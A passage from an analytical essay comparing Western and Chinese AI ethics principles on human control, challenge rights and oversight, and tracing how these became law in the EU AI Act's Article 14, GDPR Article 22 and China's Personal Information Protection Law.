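The texts agree less on who is responsible. Asilomar principle 9 covers designers and builders, and the Beijing principle "Be Responsible" covers researchers and developers. A bank that bought its software could argue that neither applies to it. The OECD holds each AI actor accountable according to its role, which would cover both the bank and its supplier. New America's translation of the Governance Principles calls for clear responsibilities for developers, users and "beneficiaries", and the Ethical Norms extend this to all interested parties.

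Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. If the loan officer has to click "confirm" under each refusal, the bank can truthfully tell the driver that a human made the decision. The EU's data protection supervisor has warned organisations against adding a person to an automated decision to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025). The warning applies to all of these texts, because a clause that makes humans responsible doesn't stop a bank from giving that responsibility to the most junior employee available.

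The evidence that the texts share a commitment to intervention is weaker. The EU guidelines, the 2024 OECD text and the Ethical Norms all provide for someone to step in while a system is running. The other texts don't clearly do so. Asilomar principle 16 deals with the choice to delegate, the OECD's 2019 text gives human determination only as an example, and the two Chinese texts of 2019 mainly call for controllable systems.

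Three texts from very different bodies agree, though all three have done so only since the OECD added its clause in 2024. Their agreement is mostly about systems. Someone should be able to switch off the bank's software, but only the EU text expressly mentions overriding a single decision, and only as an option for the bank, so the software could be switched off and the driver still not get his loan.

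The texts also largely agree that people should know about the AI. The EU guidelines, both versions of the OECD text and the Ethical Norms say that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Governance Principles contain a right to know about risks and effects, and the Beijing principles call for informed consent. Only the Asilomar principles have no general duty to inform people. This may be the most useful agreement because it is easy to check whether, for example, the bank told the driver about the software.

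### Challenging a decision and walking away

The OECD and EU texts help people challenge a decision, while China's Ethical Norms let them refuse to use an AI system, stop using it or suspend its operation.

Suppose 30 of the 300 refused customers challenge their refusals and the bank corrects all 30. The other 270 still have no loans, and the software keeps confusing people who share a name. If someone suspends the system instead, it stops making new mistakes, but all 300 refusals stand. A customer who leaves the AI mode before applying may avoid the problem, but only if he has some reason to distrust the software.

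The ability to challenge a decision matters more to someone the software has already turned down than the ability to refuse or leave the system. None of the three Chinese sets of principles lets people challenge a decision, and this is the most important difference in the comparison. The EU guidelines offer both protections, with conditions on each. The OECD text supported only challenges in 2019. Its 2024 revision added ways to stop a system, but it still doesn't let individuals refuse or leave one.

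The Chinese committee's norms don't provide for challenges to an AI system's outcome, but China's government has accepted international texts that do. The G20 principles, which it accepted in 2019, include giving people information that enables them to challenge an outcome. At UNESCO in 2021, it accepted a stronger clause, under which a member of staff can review and correct a decision. The omission from the norms therefore doesn't show that the government opposes challenges. The Asilomar principles, written in California, don't provide for them either.

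### "Always" and "gradually"

The EU guidelines and the OECD principles adjust oversight to the circumstances, while the Ethical Norms state that AI should *always* be under human control. But the norms also allow for gradual progress, since under Article 12 developers should "gradually realize" AI that people can verify, audit, supervise, trace, predict and trust. The list repeats the four qualities in the committee's 2019 principles and adds verification and prediction.

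The two articles are hard to reconcile if control means close supervision, because a system that people can't yet supervise properly can't always be under control. They are compatible if control means that someone can stop the system. The bank could then meet the "always" requirement with a working off switch while taking years to make its software auditable. This reading makes "always" less demanding and may not be what the committee intended.

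Some parts of the other texts also apply regardless of circumstances. The EU guidelines require that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight, whatever the type of system. Under the OECD's definition of a system's lifecycle, the decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is operating. Although this describes the lifecycle and doesn't grant a right, it assumes much the same freedom to stop a system as the Chinese phrase "at any time".

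One remaining difference is that the EU guidelines allow organisations to make up for weaker oversight with more testing and stricter governance, while the Ethical Norms have no such provision. A bank with extremely well-tested software could argue under the EU guidelines that it needs little human involvement in small loans. Under the norms, the software's record wouldn't affect anyone's right to refuse or suspend it.

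### Humans in general and people with jobs

Some Western texts, like the Chinese Ethical Norms, refer to humans in general rather than naming roles. The Asilomar principles give control to "humans", and so does Article 3(4) of the Ethical Norms (人类 in the Chinese original from the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会). The OECD's 2019 phrase, "human determination", doesn't identify anyone.

The norms set out duties more specifically than the OECD text because they have separate articles for each of their four activities. The OECD text mostly addresses all "AI actors" together and leaves them to work out their roles. If the bank and the software firm blamed each other for the mix-up, the norms would give the driver a better idea of which one to write to.

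The EU guidelines are the most specific about powers because they describe three forms of oversight, though they let the organisation choose among them. The Chinese norms specify who must help but are vague about who may decide. Article 17, for example, refers to "relevant parties".

Public authorities have a part in oversight under the EU guidelines and the Ethical Norms, and much less of one under the other texts, so this difference doesn't follow national lines either. The EU clause protects the authorities' ability to oversee AI. The norms give them tasks, and under Article 7 they should also define the limits of their own power. Those limits would matter to the driver if the regulator, while investigating the mix-up, collected the bank records of every customer in the city.

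### Superintelligence

On very capable future systems, the Asilomar and Beijing principles are closer to each other than to the EU or OECD texts. Each has a separate principle that mentions superintelligence. Both also warn about races to develop AI. Asilomar principle 5 calls on developers to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, and the Beijing principles, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The OECD text mentions neither superintelligence nor a race.

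The Beijing principle resembles Asilomar's more in subject than in strictness. Asilomar demands strict control measures, while the Beijing principle is closer in strength to the EU group's advice to assess long-term concerns regularly.

Unlike the Beijing principles, China's two official texts do not mention superintelligence. The Governance Principles refer only to "increasingly advanced AI", and the Ethical Norms have only a general article on the potential risks of AI development. However, the Norms' requirement of constant human control would also cover a superintelligent system, as would the OECD's clause on overriding.

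### China and the West, or short texts and long ones

We can test whether the texts divide by country with a simple count. The table below gives yes-or-no answers on five of the provisions that differ, using the OECD's 2019 wording.

| Provision | Asilomar | EU guidelines | OECD, 2019 | Beijing principles | Governance Principles | Ethical Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can override or stop a running system | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
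| People get help to challenge a decision | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| People can refuse or leave an AI service | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regulators have a part in oversight | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| A principle covers far more capable AI | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Pairs of one Chinese and one Western text match on an average of 2.3 of the five provisions, and pairs from the same side match on 2.0. This suggests that nationality is not the main reason the texts agree or differ. For example, the Asilomar principles match China's Governance Principles on all five provisions and the EU guidelines on none.

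These averages come from only 15 pairs, and some of the answers are debatable. For example, the Beijing principles get a "yes" for letting users revoke a service, although the meaning of that clause is unclear. Leaving out the Asilomar principles reverses the result, with averages of 2.25 for pairs on the same side and 1.8 for pairs on opposite sides. So the count shows no clear line between Chinese and Western texts, but it doesn't show that they are especially alike.

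The level of detail makes a much bigger difference. The two most detailed texts, the EU guidelines and the Ethical Norms, match on four of the five provisions. The four shorter texts match one another on an average of 3.5 provisions, but a detailed text and a short one match on an average of only 1.0.

This pattern arises partly because longer texts have room for more provisions, and the short ones resemble one another mainly in what they leave out. It is still a good reason not to compare a short Chinese text with a long European one and attribute every gap to China. The Governance Principles and the EU guidelines match on none of the five, while the Ethical Norms and the EU guidelines differ only on challenging a decision.

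Apart from the wording on challenges, the best evidence of a national difference comes from outside the clauses on control. Article 3(1) of the Ethical Norms, in CSET's translation, calls for giving priority to the public interest, whereas the EU group based its oversight requirement on individual autonomy. The bank could argue that its software keeps loans cheap for everyone and that one customer's objection shouldn't stop it. However, the same article calls for respect for human rights, and the norms don't include a rule for settling conflicts between those rights and the public interest.

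## Explanations for the differences

Researchers usually attribute the differences between Chinese and European AI principles to culture or politics. A third explanation is that the texts are different types of document, which would differ even if one country had written them all. Document type explains most of the differences in detail. Politics best explains why human control restrains Chinese companies more than the Chinese state, and culture mainly explains the vocabulary.

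### Confucius and the Enlightenment

The main cultural account is *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021, published in a journal in 2022) by Pascale Fung, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, and Hubert Etienne. Fung and Etienne compared the EU expert group's guidelines with China's 2019 Governance Principles because they doubted that the many sets of AI principles reflect a real consensus.

Fung and Etienne trace the Chinese principles to the Confucian value of harmony. *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, Fung's short version for the World Economic Forum, describes harmony as a balance people reach by controlling extreme passions and avoiding conflict. On this view, the principles guide developers towards improving society and rely on their self-discipline. The EU's principles come from the Enlightenment, start from individual rights and aim to prevent specific harms.

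The two traditions also differ in how much they trust rulers. *Confucius, cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Wright, 2022), a summary of the published article, explains that Confucian societies put an elite in charge and trust it to do the right thing, while European rules are partly meant to stop a political elite from abusing its power.

This theory predicts that Chinese texts will call for good developers to build good systems, while European texts will give people powers they can use against developers and officials. The Governance Principles and the EU guidelines differ in roughly this way on human control, so the theory is worth testing properly.

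### "As much as possible"

Fung's clearest example is bias. The EU guidelines require AI to be fair, while the Chinese principles call for eliminating prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". She takes this as a sign of two kinds of morality, a European one that sets strict duties and a Chinese one that sets an ideal people can meet to different degrees.

The phrase "as much as possible" appears in an English version of the principles but not in the Chinese original. The original, by the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, has 消除偏见和歧视, "eliminate bias and discrimination", with no qualifier, and New America translates it that way. China Daily published the English version, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on the same day as the original.

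That version differs from the Chinese in other places too:

| Chinese | Close to the literal sense | China Daily | New America |
|---|---|---|---|
| 消除偏见和歧视 | Eliminate bias and discrimination | "eliminated as much as possible" | "eliminate bias and discrimination" |
| 禁止滥用、恶用 | Prohibit abuse and malicious use | "prevent" them "by all means" | "prohibit abuse and malicious application" |
| 反对 (illegal use of personal data) | Oppose | "strictly prohibited" | "combat" |
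| 防范 (use of AI for illegal activities) | Guard against | "strictly prohibited" | "Prevent" |
| No equivalent | | "high vigilance should be maintained" | No equivalent |

The English version is softer than the Chinese on bias and harsher on illegal activities, so it doesn't reliably show how strict the committee meant to be. A qualifier that appears only in English can't be evidence of a Confucian way of thinking, though Fung and Etienne had some reason to trust the English version because it carries the committee's name.

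Under the EU guidelines, discriminatory bias "should be removed in the collection phase" only "where possible," in a passage on unfair bias that PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* reproduces. The Chinese original is stricter on this point because it lacks this qualifier.

The second row of the table also weakens the contrast between promoting good and preventing harm, because the Chinese text's first principle includes an outright prohibition.

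The Chinese text supports some of the evidence. It includes "self-discipline" (自律) and the continuous improvement of transparency, which Fung contrasts with the EU's outright requirement. Even the clause on bias provides for eliminating it by "continuously" raising the level of technology. The gradual tone is therefore present in the original, but it may not come from Confucianism. Wu and colleagues, one of whom sat on the committee, found in 2020 that most methods for checking AI were immature, and an engineer in any country might respond to that by promising gradual progress.

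### Other tests of the cultural account

In September 2021, the Chinese committee that issued the 2019 principles also issued the Ethical Norms, which contain prohibitions and powers to refuse and halt AI. Fung and Etienne's paper, posted seven weeks later, covers only the 2019 principles. Confucian culture can't have changed much in the 27 months between the two documents, so it doesn't explain why the committee left out a power to halt AI in 2019 and included one in 2021.

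Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, argues that the norms, too, draw on Confucian thought when they call for harmony between people and computers and for "self-reflection and self-discipline" (自省自律). She is probably right about the wording, but the norms also let humans halt an AI system at any time, so Confucian vocabulary is clearly compatible with strong human powers over machines.

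Di Toro also understands harmony differently from Fung. Following the philosopher Li Chenyang, she describes it as a process of reconciling differences through "creative tension", and she quotes Confucius's saying that the noble person is in harmony but does not conform. An employee who overrules the software disturbs harmony as Fung understands it, but may be practising it by Di Toro's definition. If the tradition supports both readings, it is not a basis for predicting what a clause on human control will contain.

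She finds a subtler contrast in the status of human beings. The EU guidelines give them a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy", whereas a 2022 position paper from China's foreign ministry calls for "people-centered" AI and doesn't mention primacy. This may be a real difference in philosophy, but it had little effect on the Ethical Norms, which make humans ultimately responsible and keep AI always under their control.

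Fung's explanation based on science fiction is weaker. She suggests that films such as *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix* taught Westerners to fear rebellious machines, while Asian cultures see robots as pets and companions. She uses this contrast to explain why the EU guidelines call for a "fall back plan" and the Chinese principles for continuous improvement. According to the European Commission, however, the plan is there "in case something goes wrong", which includes ordinary technical failures such as a server crash as well as a machine rebellion.

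The Beijing principles give superintelligence more prominence than the EU guidelines do, which counts against films as the cause of the differences. If films were the cause, the EU text should also contain more about machines escaping control than the Chinese texts do.

Fung also writes that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's full access to their data, but MERICS reports evidence that makes "readily" doubtful. In a 2019 survey, over 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition, and apps that tracked people's health and location during the Covid-19 outbreak drew public criticism. This evidence doesn't refute Fung, since people can trust their government in general and still dislike being watched, but it suggests that acceptance has limits.

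Finally, the two cultures are not isolated from each other. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* examined posts on the Chinese platform WeChat and found that 30.1% of authors cited American sources, 8.4% European ones and 28.9% both. Some posts discussed how to apply the EU guidelines in Chinese schools and hospitals. Fung herself points out that Chinese reformers adopted "Mr. Science" from the West in 1919 and rejected Confucius, and that later leaders revived the "harmonious society". Harmony is an old value, but its inclusion in official documents is also a recent political choice.

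### What the two governments wanted from AI

China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world leader by 2030 and to build an industry worth a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, according to *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020). *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) later concluded that China's strategy focused mainly on innovation, with a more recent emphasis on "common prosperity", while the EU's focused on achieving ethical outcomes by protecting fundamental rights.

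*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, summarises more of that comparison. China and the EU both wanted leadership in AI, economic growth and social welfare. But the Chinese effort began with a shock, when the program AlphaGo beat champions of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, while the EU was responding to the harms of AI that was already spreading. China also wanted military advantages, whereas the EU leaves defence to its member states.

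China also tends to deal with problems as they arise, while the EU tries to avoid them in advance. This difference fits some of the clauses on control. The EU group wanted fundamental rights to be assessed before development starts. The Chinese principles call for finding and resolving risks promptly, and the power to halt a system at any time is useful mainly once something has gone wrong.

The aims differ less in the principle sets than in the strategies. The EU's expert group, the AI HLEG, wrote in its 2018 draft that ethics was "key to enable responsible competitiveness" and that it didn't want to stifle innovation. Roberts and colleagues also compared whole strategies, so their work can't show that a wish for growth produced any particular phrase about control.

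Jiang's review of earlier literature lists "uncontrollability" as a concern specific to Chinese scholars and human oversight as a remedy specific to EU research. This resembles the split between controllability and oversight in the principle sets. But Jiang warns that these findings rest on a limited close reading. Also, one of the sources classed as EU research is the Harvard study by Jessica Fjeld's team, which covered documents from many countries.

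The thesis then compares 844 articles by researchers at Chinese institutions with 598 by researchers at EU institutions. Jiang used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify the topics each article discussed, and corrected the results against 78 articles that people had annotated. This provides much broader evidence than comparing two documents, but it measures what academics write about, which may differ from what committees adopt.

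### Whether human control limits the state

The political explanation is strongest on who is exempt. MERICS found that Chinese data rules restricted companies but left the government with nearly unrestrained power to collect and use personal data for policing. This fits the leadership's ranking of national security and stability above privacy and individual rights.

The wording of the 2019 principles doesn't exempt the state. The opening sentence addresses all parties involved in AI development, and the privacy principle opposes *any* illegal collection or use of personal information, although Fung writes that the Chinese privacy guidelines target only private companies. The loophole is the word "illegal" (非法), since the state decides what is legal. MERICS made a similar point about the data protection law that China was drafting at the time. The law would apply to government bodies too,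 but they could always invoke national security or the public interest.

The treatment of Uighurs in Xinjiang shows that a general clause on human control may do little to restrain a government. MERICS describes large-scale surveillance there, in which AI plays a big role, and the detention of at least one million Muslims in camps. It adds that humans still decide whom to designate as a terrorist. This is human control in the broadest sense, but it does not protect the people whom officials send to the camps.

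More oversight of the software wouldn't necessarily help someone the government wants to detain. If an official checks every match and corrects the camera's mistakes, the system may detain fewer people by accident, but it will still detain everyone the government wants detained. That person needs limits on the official, and rules that place humans above machines don't provide them. Article 7 of the Ethical Norms calls for officials to define the boundaries of their power when they manage AI, but not when they use it.

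Companies have little reason to enforce ethical principles against the state, which is often a major customer. MERICS lists the facial recognition company Megvii among the firms linked to software for tracking minorities, and a Megvii executive sat on the committee that wrote the Governance Principles.

Private companies face more pressure. According to MERICS, a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou in 2019 for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won. When the face-swapping app ZAO caused public outrage that August, regulators quickly ordered its owner to make changes.

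The state can also control AI through companies. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the government must approve every Chinese language model before release, and companies have to censor content or risk fines and closure. The state may therefore consider a model controllable if it reliably avoids certain subjects. This practice dates from 2023, so it doesn't prove what the committee meant by "controllable" four years earlier.

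The EU guidelines are voluntary, so they wouldn't stop a determined government either. But they rest on fundamental rights in treaties that bind governments, so citizens can also rely on those rights. MERICS acknowledges that other countries also use and export AI for surveillance, but argues that China stands out for the scale of its ambition to strengthen authoritarian rule with AI.

However, *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) attributes China's approach to a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies, which the government cultivates and leads. MERICS similarly found several groups with their own interests, and considered many scholars' ethical concerns genuine. It would therefore be wrong to treat every Chinese clause as an instrument of the Communist Party.

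Interpretations of "human-machine harmony" differ widely. MERICS suggests that the phrase may indicate an intention to prepare society for more monitoring. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing principles, connects harmony with an ideal in Chinese philosophy of life forms evolving together instead of competing. The phrase is too vague to determine which interpretation is closer to what the committee meant.

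Political approaches to AI also differ within the West. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a 2026 University of Turku post, contrasts the EU's rights-based approach with a market-driven American one. Contrasting democracies with a one-party state would miss this difference and wouldn't explain why the Asilomar principles, written in California, give people so few powers over a running system.

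### A pledge, a checklist, a treaty-like text and a set of norms

The Asilomar principles represented only the views of the people who signed them, so a detailed list of duties for hospitals or regulators would have been odd. The EU group wrote for organisations that would assess their own systems, so it had to break oversight into things they could check. The OECD needed 42 governments to agree, and phrases such as "appropriate to the context" make agreement easier. The Chinese committee wrote its 2021 norms for officials, developers, suppliers and users, and had to give each group its own duties.

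The best evidence for this explanation is that Chinese texts differ from one another despite sharing a culture and political system. The 2019 industry pledge and the committee's longer norms clearly provide for people to step in while a system is running, but the committee's eight short principles do not, and neither do the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's principles, which were proposed only "as an initiative".

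Zeng also worked on documents with very different provisions. He contributed to all three Chinese texts and to UNESCO's first draft, but only the UNESCO text lets a member of staff review and correct a decision. He was, however, only one of several contributors to most of these texts.

The type of document also affects which comparisons are fair. Fung and Etienne sensibly compared texts by two expert groups that public authorities had appointed. But the Chinese text has only eight paragraphs, while the EU text is a full set of guidelines with an assessment list, so some of the "softness" they found in the Chinese text may simply be brevity. The Ethical Norms would have been a closer match for the EU guidelines.

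In a 2020 essay for Nesta, Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, found "more similarities than differences at this point" between Chinese AI ethics and approaches elsewhere, with harmony as the one exception. She expected the similarities because AI and public services are similar everywhere. Her essay is mainly about public services and doesn't compare clauses on control. It also describes the long-term outlook of the Beijing principles as unique, though the Asilomar principles had a section on long-term issues two years earlier.

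Researchers' aims probably influence whether they find agreement or disagreement between the principles. Fung and Etienne set out to question a consensus, while Gal hoped to encourage cooperation. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) also looked for common ground in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, because they thought geopolitical tensions had drawn attention to areas of conflict. Lists of principles are usually vague enough to support either conclusion.

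The type of document does not fully explain the differences. The OECD and UNESCO texts are both non-binding recommendations negotiated by governments, yet UNESCO's is far more detailed on oversight. Governments also choose which type of document to issue and whom to appoint to draft it, so politics had influenced the EU and Chinese texts before drafting began.

### The missing right to challenge a decision

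The most important gap in the Chinese principle sets is that they give people no way to challenge an AI system's decision, and none of the three explanations accounts for it well.

Confucian conflict avoidance does not seem to be enough to explain why the Chinese principles lack a right to challenge AI decisions. The Asilomar principles also lack this right, and Confucianism is not an obvious explanation there. A culture that avoids conflict might discourage complaints, but a man in Hangzhou still sued a wildlife park over its use of facial recognition.

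The political explanation is more plausible. A ministry might worry that if people could challenge a bank's software, they would soon expect to challenge the police's. Yet a right to halt a whole system is far more disruptive than a right to complain about one decision, so a government worried about its own power should have objected to the right to halt first. A preference for dealing with problems as they arise doesn't explain the difference either, because a complaints procedure is a way of doing that.

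Brevity does not explain the difference either. The Ethical Norms have 25 articles but none on the information people need to make a challenge, which the OECD covered in part of one principle.

China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) may have left complaints to other rules, or may never have considered them. Its announcement of the norms mentions research, joint drafting and a round of consultation, and lists public concerns about privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness. It doesn't state whether anyone proposed a right to challenge decisions.

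## What became of the provisions in law

The European and Chinese principles differed most on challenging a decision. Binding law has narrowed that gap, and both the EU and China now give people some protection from decisions that software makes alone. But a new gap has opened over stopping a system, because EU law will require a stop function from December 2027, while China's right to halt an AI system is still in the non-binding Ethical Norms.

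Credit is a good test because both EU and Chinese law cover it. In the earlier examples, a bank refused a bus driver a €12,000 loan because his file contained another man's debt, and a lender turned down a noodle shop owner because her shop had no income for two months after a fire. Suppose he lives in the EU, she lives in China, and software alone made both decisions.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

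Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they belong to products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already have to meet the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The bank's software comes under Annex III, but an app that recommends songs comes under neither annex, so Article 14 does not apply to it.

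The main duty is on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The people whom the bank assigns to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
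- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

The fourth power would help the driver most, because a loan officer who knows him could reverse the refusal of his loan without taking the whole system out of service. The EU expert group had let each organisation decide whether its oversight included overriding a decision, but the Act requires the provider to make overriding possible.

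The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement covers cases where switching a system off is itself dangerous, such as an electronic gate that traps residents when switched off. The Ethical Norms do not address such cases.

Article 14 also has limits. It requires overseers to have these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it gives none to the driver, who depends on a bank employee being willing to use them.

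Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. It also calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system itself can't override. This is the closest the Act's oversight provisions come to the Asilomar concern about machines that escape control, but a recital doesn't create duties of its own.

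### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which means picking people out at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

Suppose a football stadium uses cameras to find banned fans, and the system wrongly matches a visitor's face to a banned fan's. Two trained stewards would each have to compare the images separately before anyone removed the visitor. The stadium would not have complied if the second steward simply trusted the first.

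The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only if EU or national law treats the two-person rule as disproportionate there. A false match can harm someone far more at a border than at a stadium, and Green's review found that London police trusted such matches too readily. The exception therefore weakens the rule where a mistake may do most harm, although the rest of Article 14 still applies.

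### What came from the guidelines

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act acknowledges the expert group's influence and names its seven principles. It describes human agency and oversight as requiring that AI work in a way that people can appropriately control and oversee. It also calls for the principles to serve as a basis for codes of conduct under the Act.

Article 14 and the guidelines both cover stop buttons, overriding and over-reliance. The resemblance is strong, but the recital doesn't trace any clause of Article 14 to a particular passage in the guidelines. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't include the group's three forms of oversight, such as human-in-the-loop, or the group's rule that organisations with less oversight should do more testing.

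It is still unclear how anyone will check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a loan officer has an override button, but would need an experiment to find out whether she presses it for the right applicants.

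Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to human oversight, intended for use until European standards are ready. The guide refers companies to a draft standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

### A duty that starts in December 2027

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards (Yang Qingfeng et al., 2026). The EU's legislators chose fixed dates instead, and the amending law entered into force in July 2026.

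The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two dates:

- *2 December 2027* for the purposes in Annex III, such as credit scoring
- *2 August 2028* for AI in products under Annex I

The legislators justified the new schedule by saying that standards and the national enforcement authorities were late, so complying on time would have cost companies much more. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, calls the new schedule the most important change in practical terms.

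The wording of Article 14 did not change, but three other amendments affect how much it will achieve.

The first concerns older systems. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The driver's bank could therefore buy software in 2029 that wasn't designed to meet Article 14.

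Under the second, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 14, apply to some AI under Annex I if product law already gives equivalent protection. This doesn't affect the driver, because credit scoring is in Annex III.

The third change concerns how well staff understand AI. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. This is in tension with Article 14's requirement for human oversight, because a loan officer who doesn't understand an AI system's score is a poor safeguard.

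### Decisions that software makes alone

Some protections for Europeans apply before 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and its Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The expert group took the right in its guidelines from data protection law, which already included it.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law is a counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. According to China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021), China adopted the law on 20 August 2021 and it took effect on 1 November. The table compares the two articles, using GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* and China Daily's English version of the Chinese law, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

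| Question | GDPR, Article 22 | Chinese law, Article 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Automated, with a possible significant impact on a person's rights and interests |
| What is the main right? | Not to be subject to the decision | To refuse a decision made "only through automated decision making" |
| What are the exceptions? | A contract that needs it, a law that authorises it, or explicit consent | None in the article |
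| Can the person get an explanation? | Other articles cover this | Yes, a right to request clarification |
| Can the person get human review? | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Not mentioned |
| Can the person contest the decision? | Yes, under the same two exceptions | Not mentioned |

The driver's bank might argue that it needs automation to offer loans at all, because it receives thousands of applications a day. If that argument succeeds, the contract exception applies, and the bank must let him give his side, contest the refusal and ask for a person to step in. He can then point out that the debt isn't his. The bank doesn't have to give him the loan, but an employee has to deal with what he says.

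The shop owner can ask her lender to explain the refusal and learn that the two months without income counted against her. She can also reject a decision made by software alone. The Chinese right looks stronger at first because the lender can't avoid it by citing a contract or her consent.

Article 24 is weak in that it doesn't specify what happens after a loan applicant refuses an automated decision. The lender might give her file to an employee, which would amount to human review, or it might close the application, leaving her with neither a decision nor a loan. Under Article 16, a company normally can't deny someone a service for withholding consent to the use of her data, but refusing an automated decision isn't clearly the same as withholding consent.

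Both rights apply only when software makes the decision alone or nearly alone. If an employee clicks "confirm" under each refusal, a lender may claim that a person made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

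The same judgment bears on an older dispute about whether Article 22 prohibits automated individual decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) argued in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences. A prohibition requires the bank to justify its software even if no customer complains, while a right to object doesn't help customers who don't know about the software. The court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The Chinese wording, a right to refuse, reads more like a right each person has to invoke.

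Article 22 may still change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says a second omnibus proposal, on data rules, would move the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing article remains in force.

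The Ethical Norms have no clause on challenging a decision. China's legislature had adopted Article 24 five weeks before the committee published the norms, so the committee may have thought that the new law dealt with the matter, though nothing in its announcement confirms this. Article 24 also resembles the "right to know and right to choose" in the committee's 2019 principles, but the texts do not show whether the principles influenced the law.

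### Whether the Chinese right works against the state

On paper, the shop owner has the same rights if a government office, rather than a lender, uses the software. Under Article 33, the law covers state bodies except where special provisions apply. None of those provisions concerns automated decisions, so Xixin Wang, a law professor at Peking University, concludes in *China* (2026) that Article 24 should bind the state too.

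Chinese authorities use automation in policing, courts, public health and other areas, but Wang reports that no citizen has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision.

His main example is from Henan province in 2022. Local officials turned people's Covid-19 health codes red because those people were planning to protest over a banking fraud. The red codes restricted their movement and kept them away from the demonstrations. After a public outcry, the only consequence was that a few low-ranking officials were demoted, which left the impression that the law was "more or less powerless" against the state.

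A right to refuse solely automated decisions probably wouldn't have helped the protesters, because officials, not software, had chosen whom to mark. Other parts of the law, such as the ban on illegal use of personal data, fit the case better.

### Chinese rules and frameworks since 2022

China has since issued many narrower documents on AI. The table shows which are binding and what provisions they contain on human control.

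| Document | Binding? | Whom it covers | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules, March 2022 | Yes | Services that use algorithms to push content to users in China | An option to turn off personalised recommendations |
| Science ethics review measures, 2023 (trial) | Yes | Institutions that carry out research | Institutions review their own projects |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | No | Governments, with requests to developers | AI "always" under human control |
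| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Developers, providers and users | Repeats the "always" formula |
| General guide to safe AI use, January 2026 (draft) | No | Organisations that use AI | Human takeover and emergency shutdown |
| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 (trial) | Yes | Organisations that develop AI | Review of whether a system is controllable; outside experts for some systems |
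| Human-like interaction measures, 2026 | Yes | Providers of chatbots that imitate people | In the 2025 draft, an easy exit and human takeover in emergencies |

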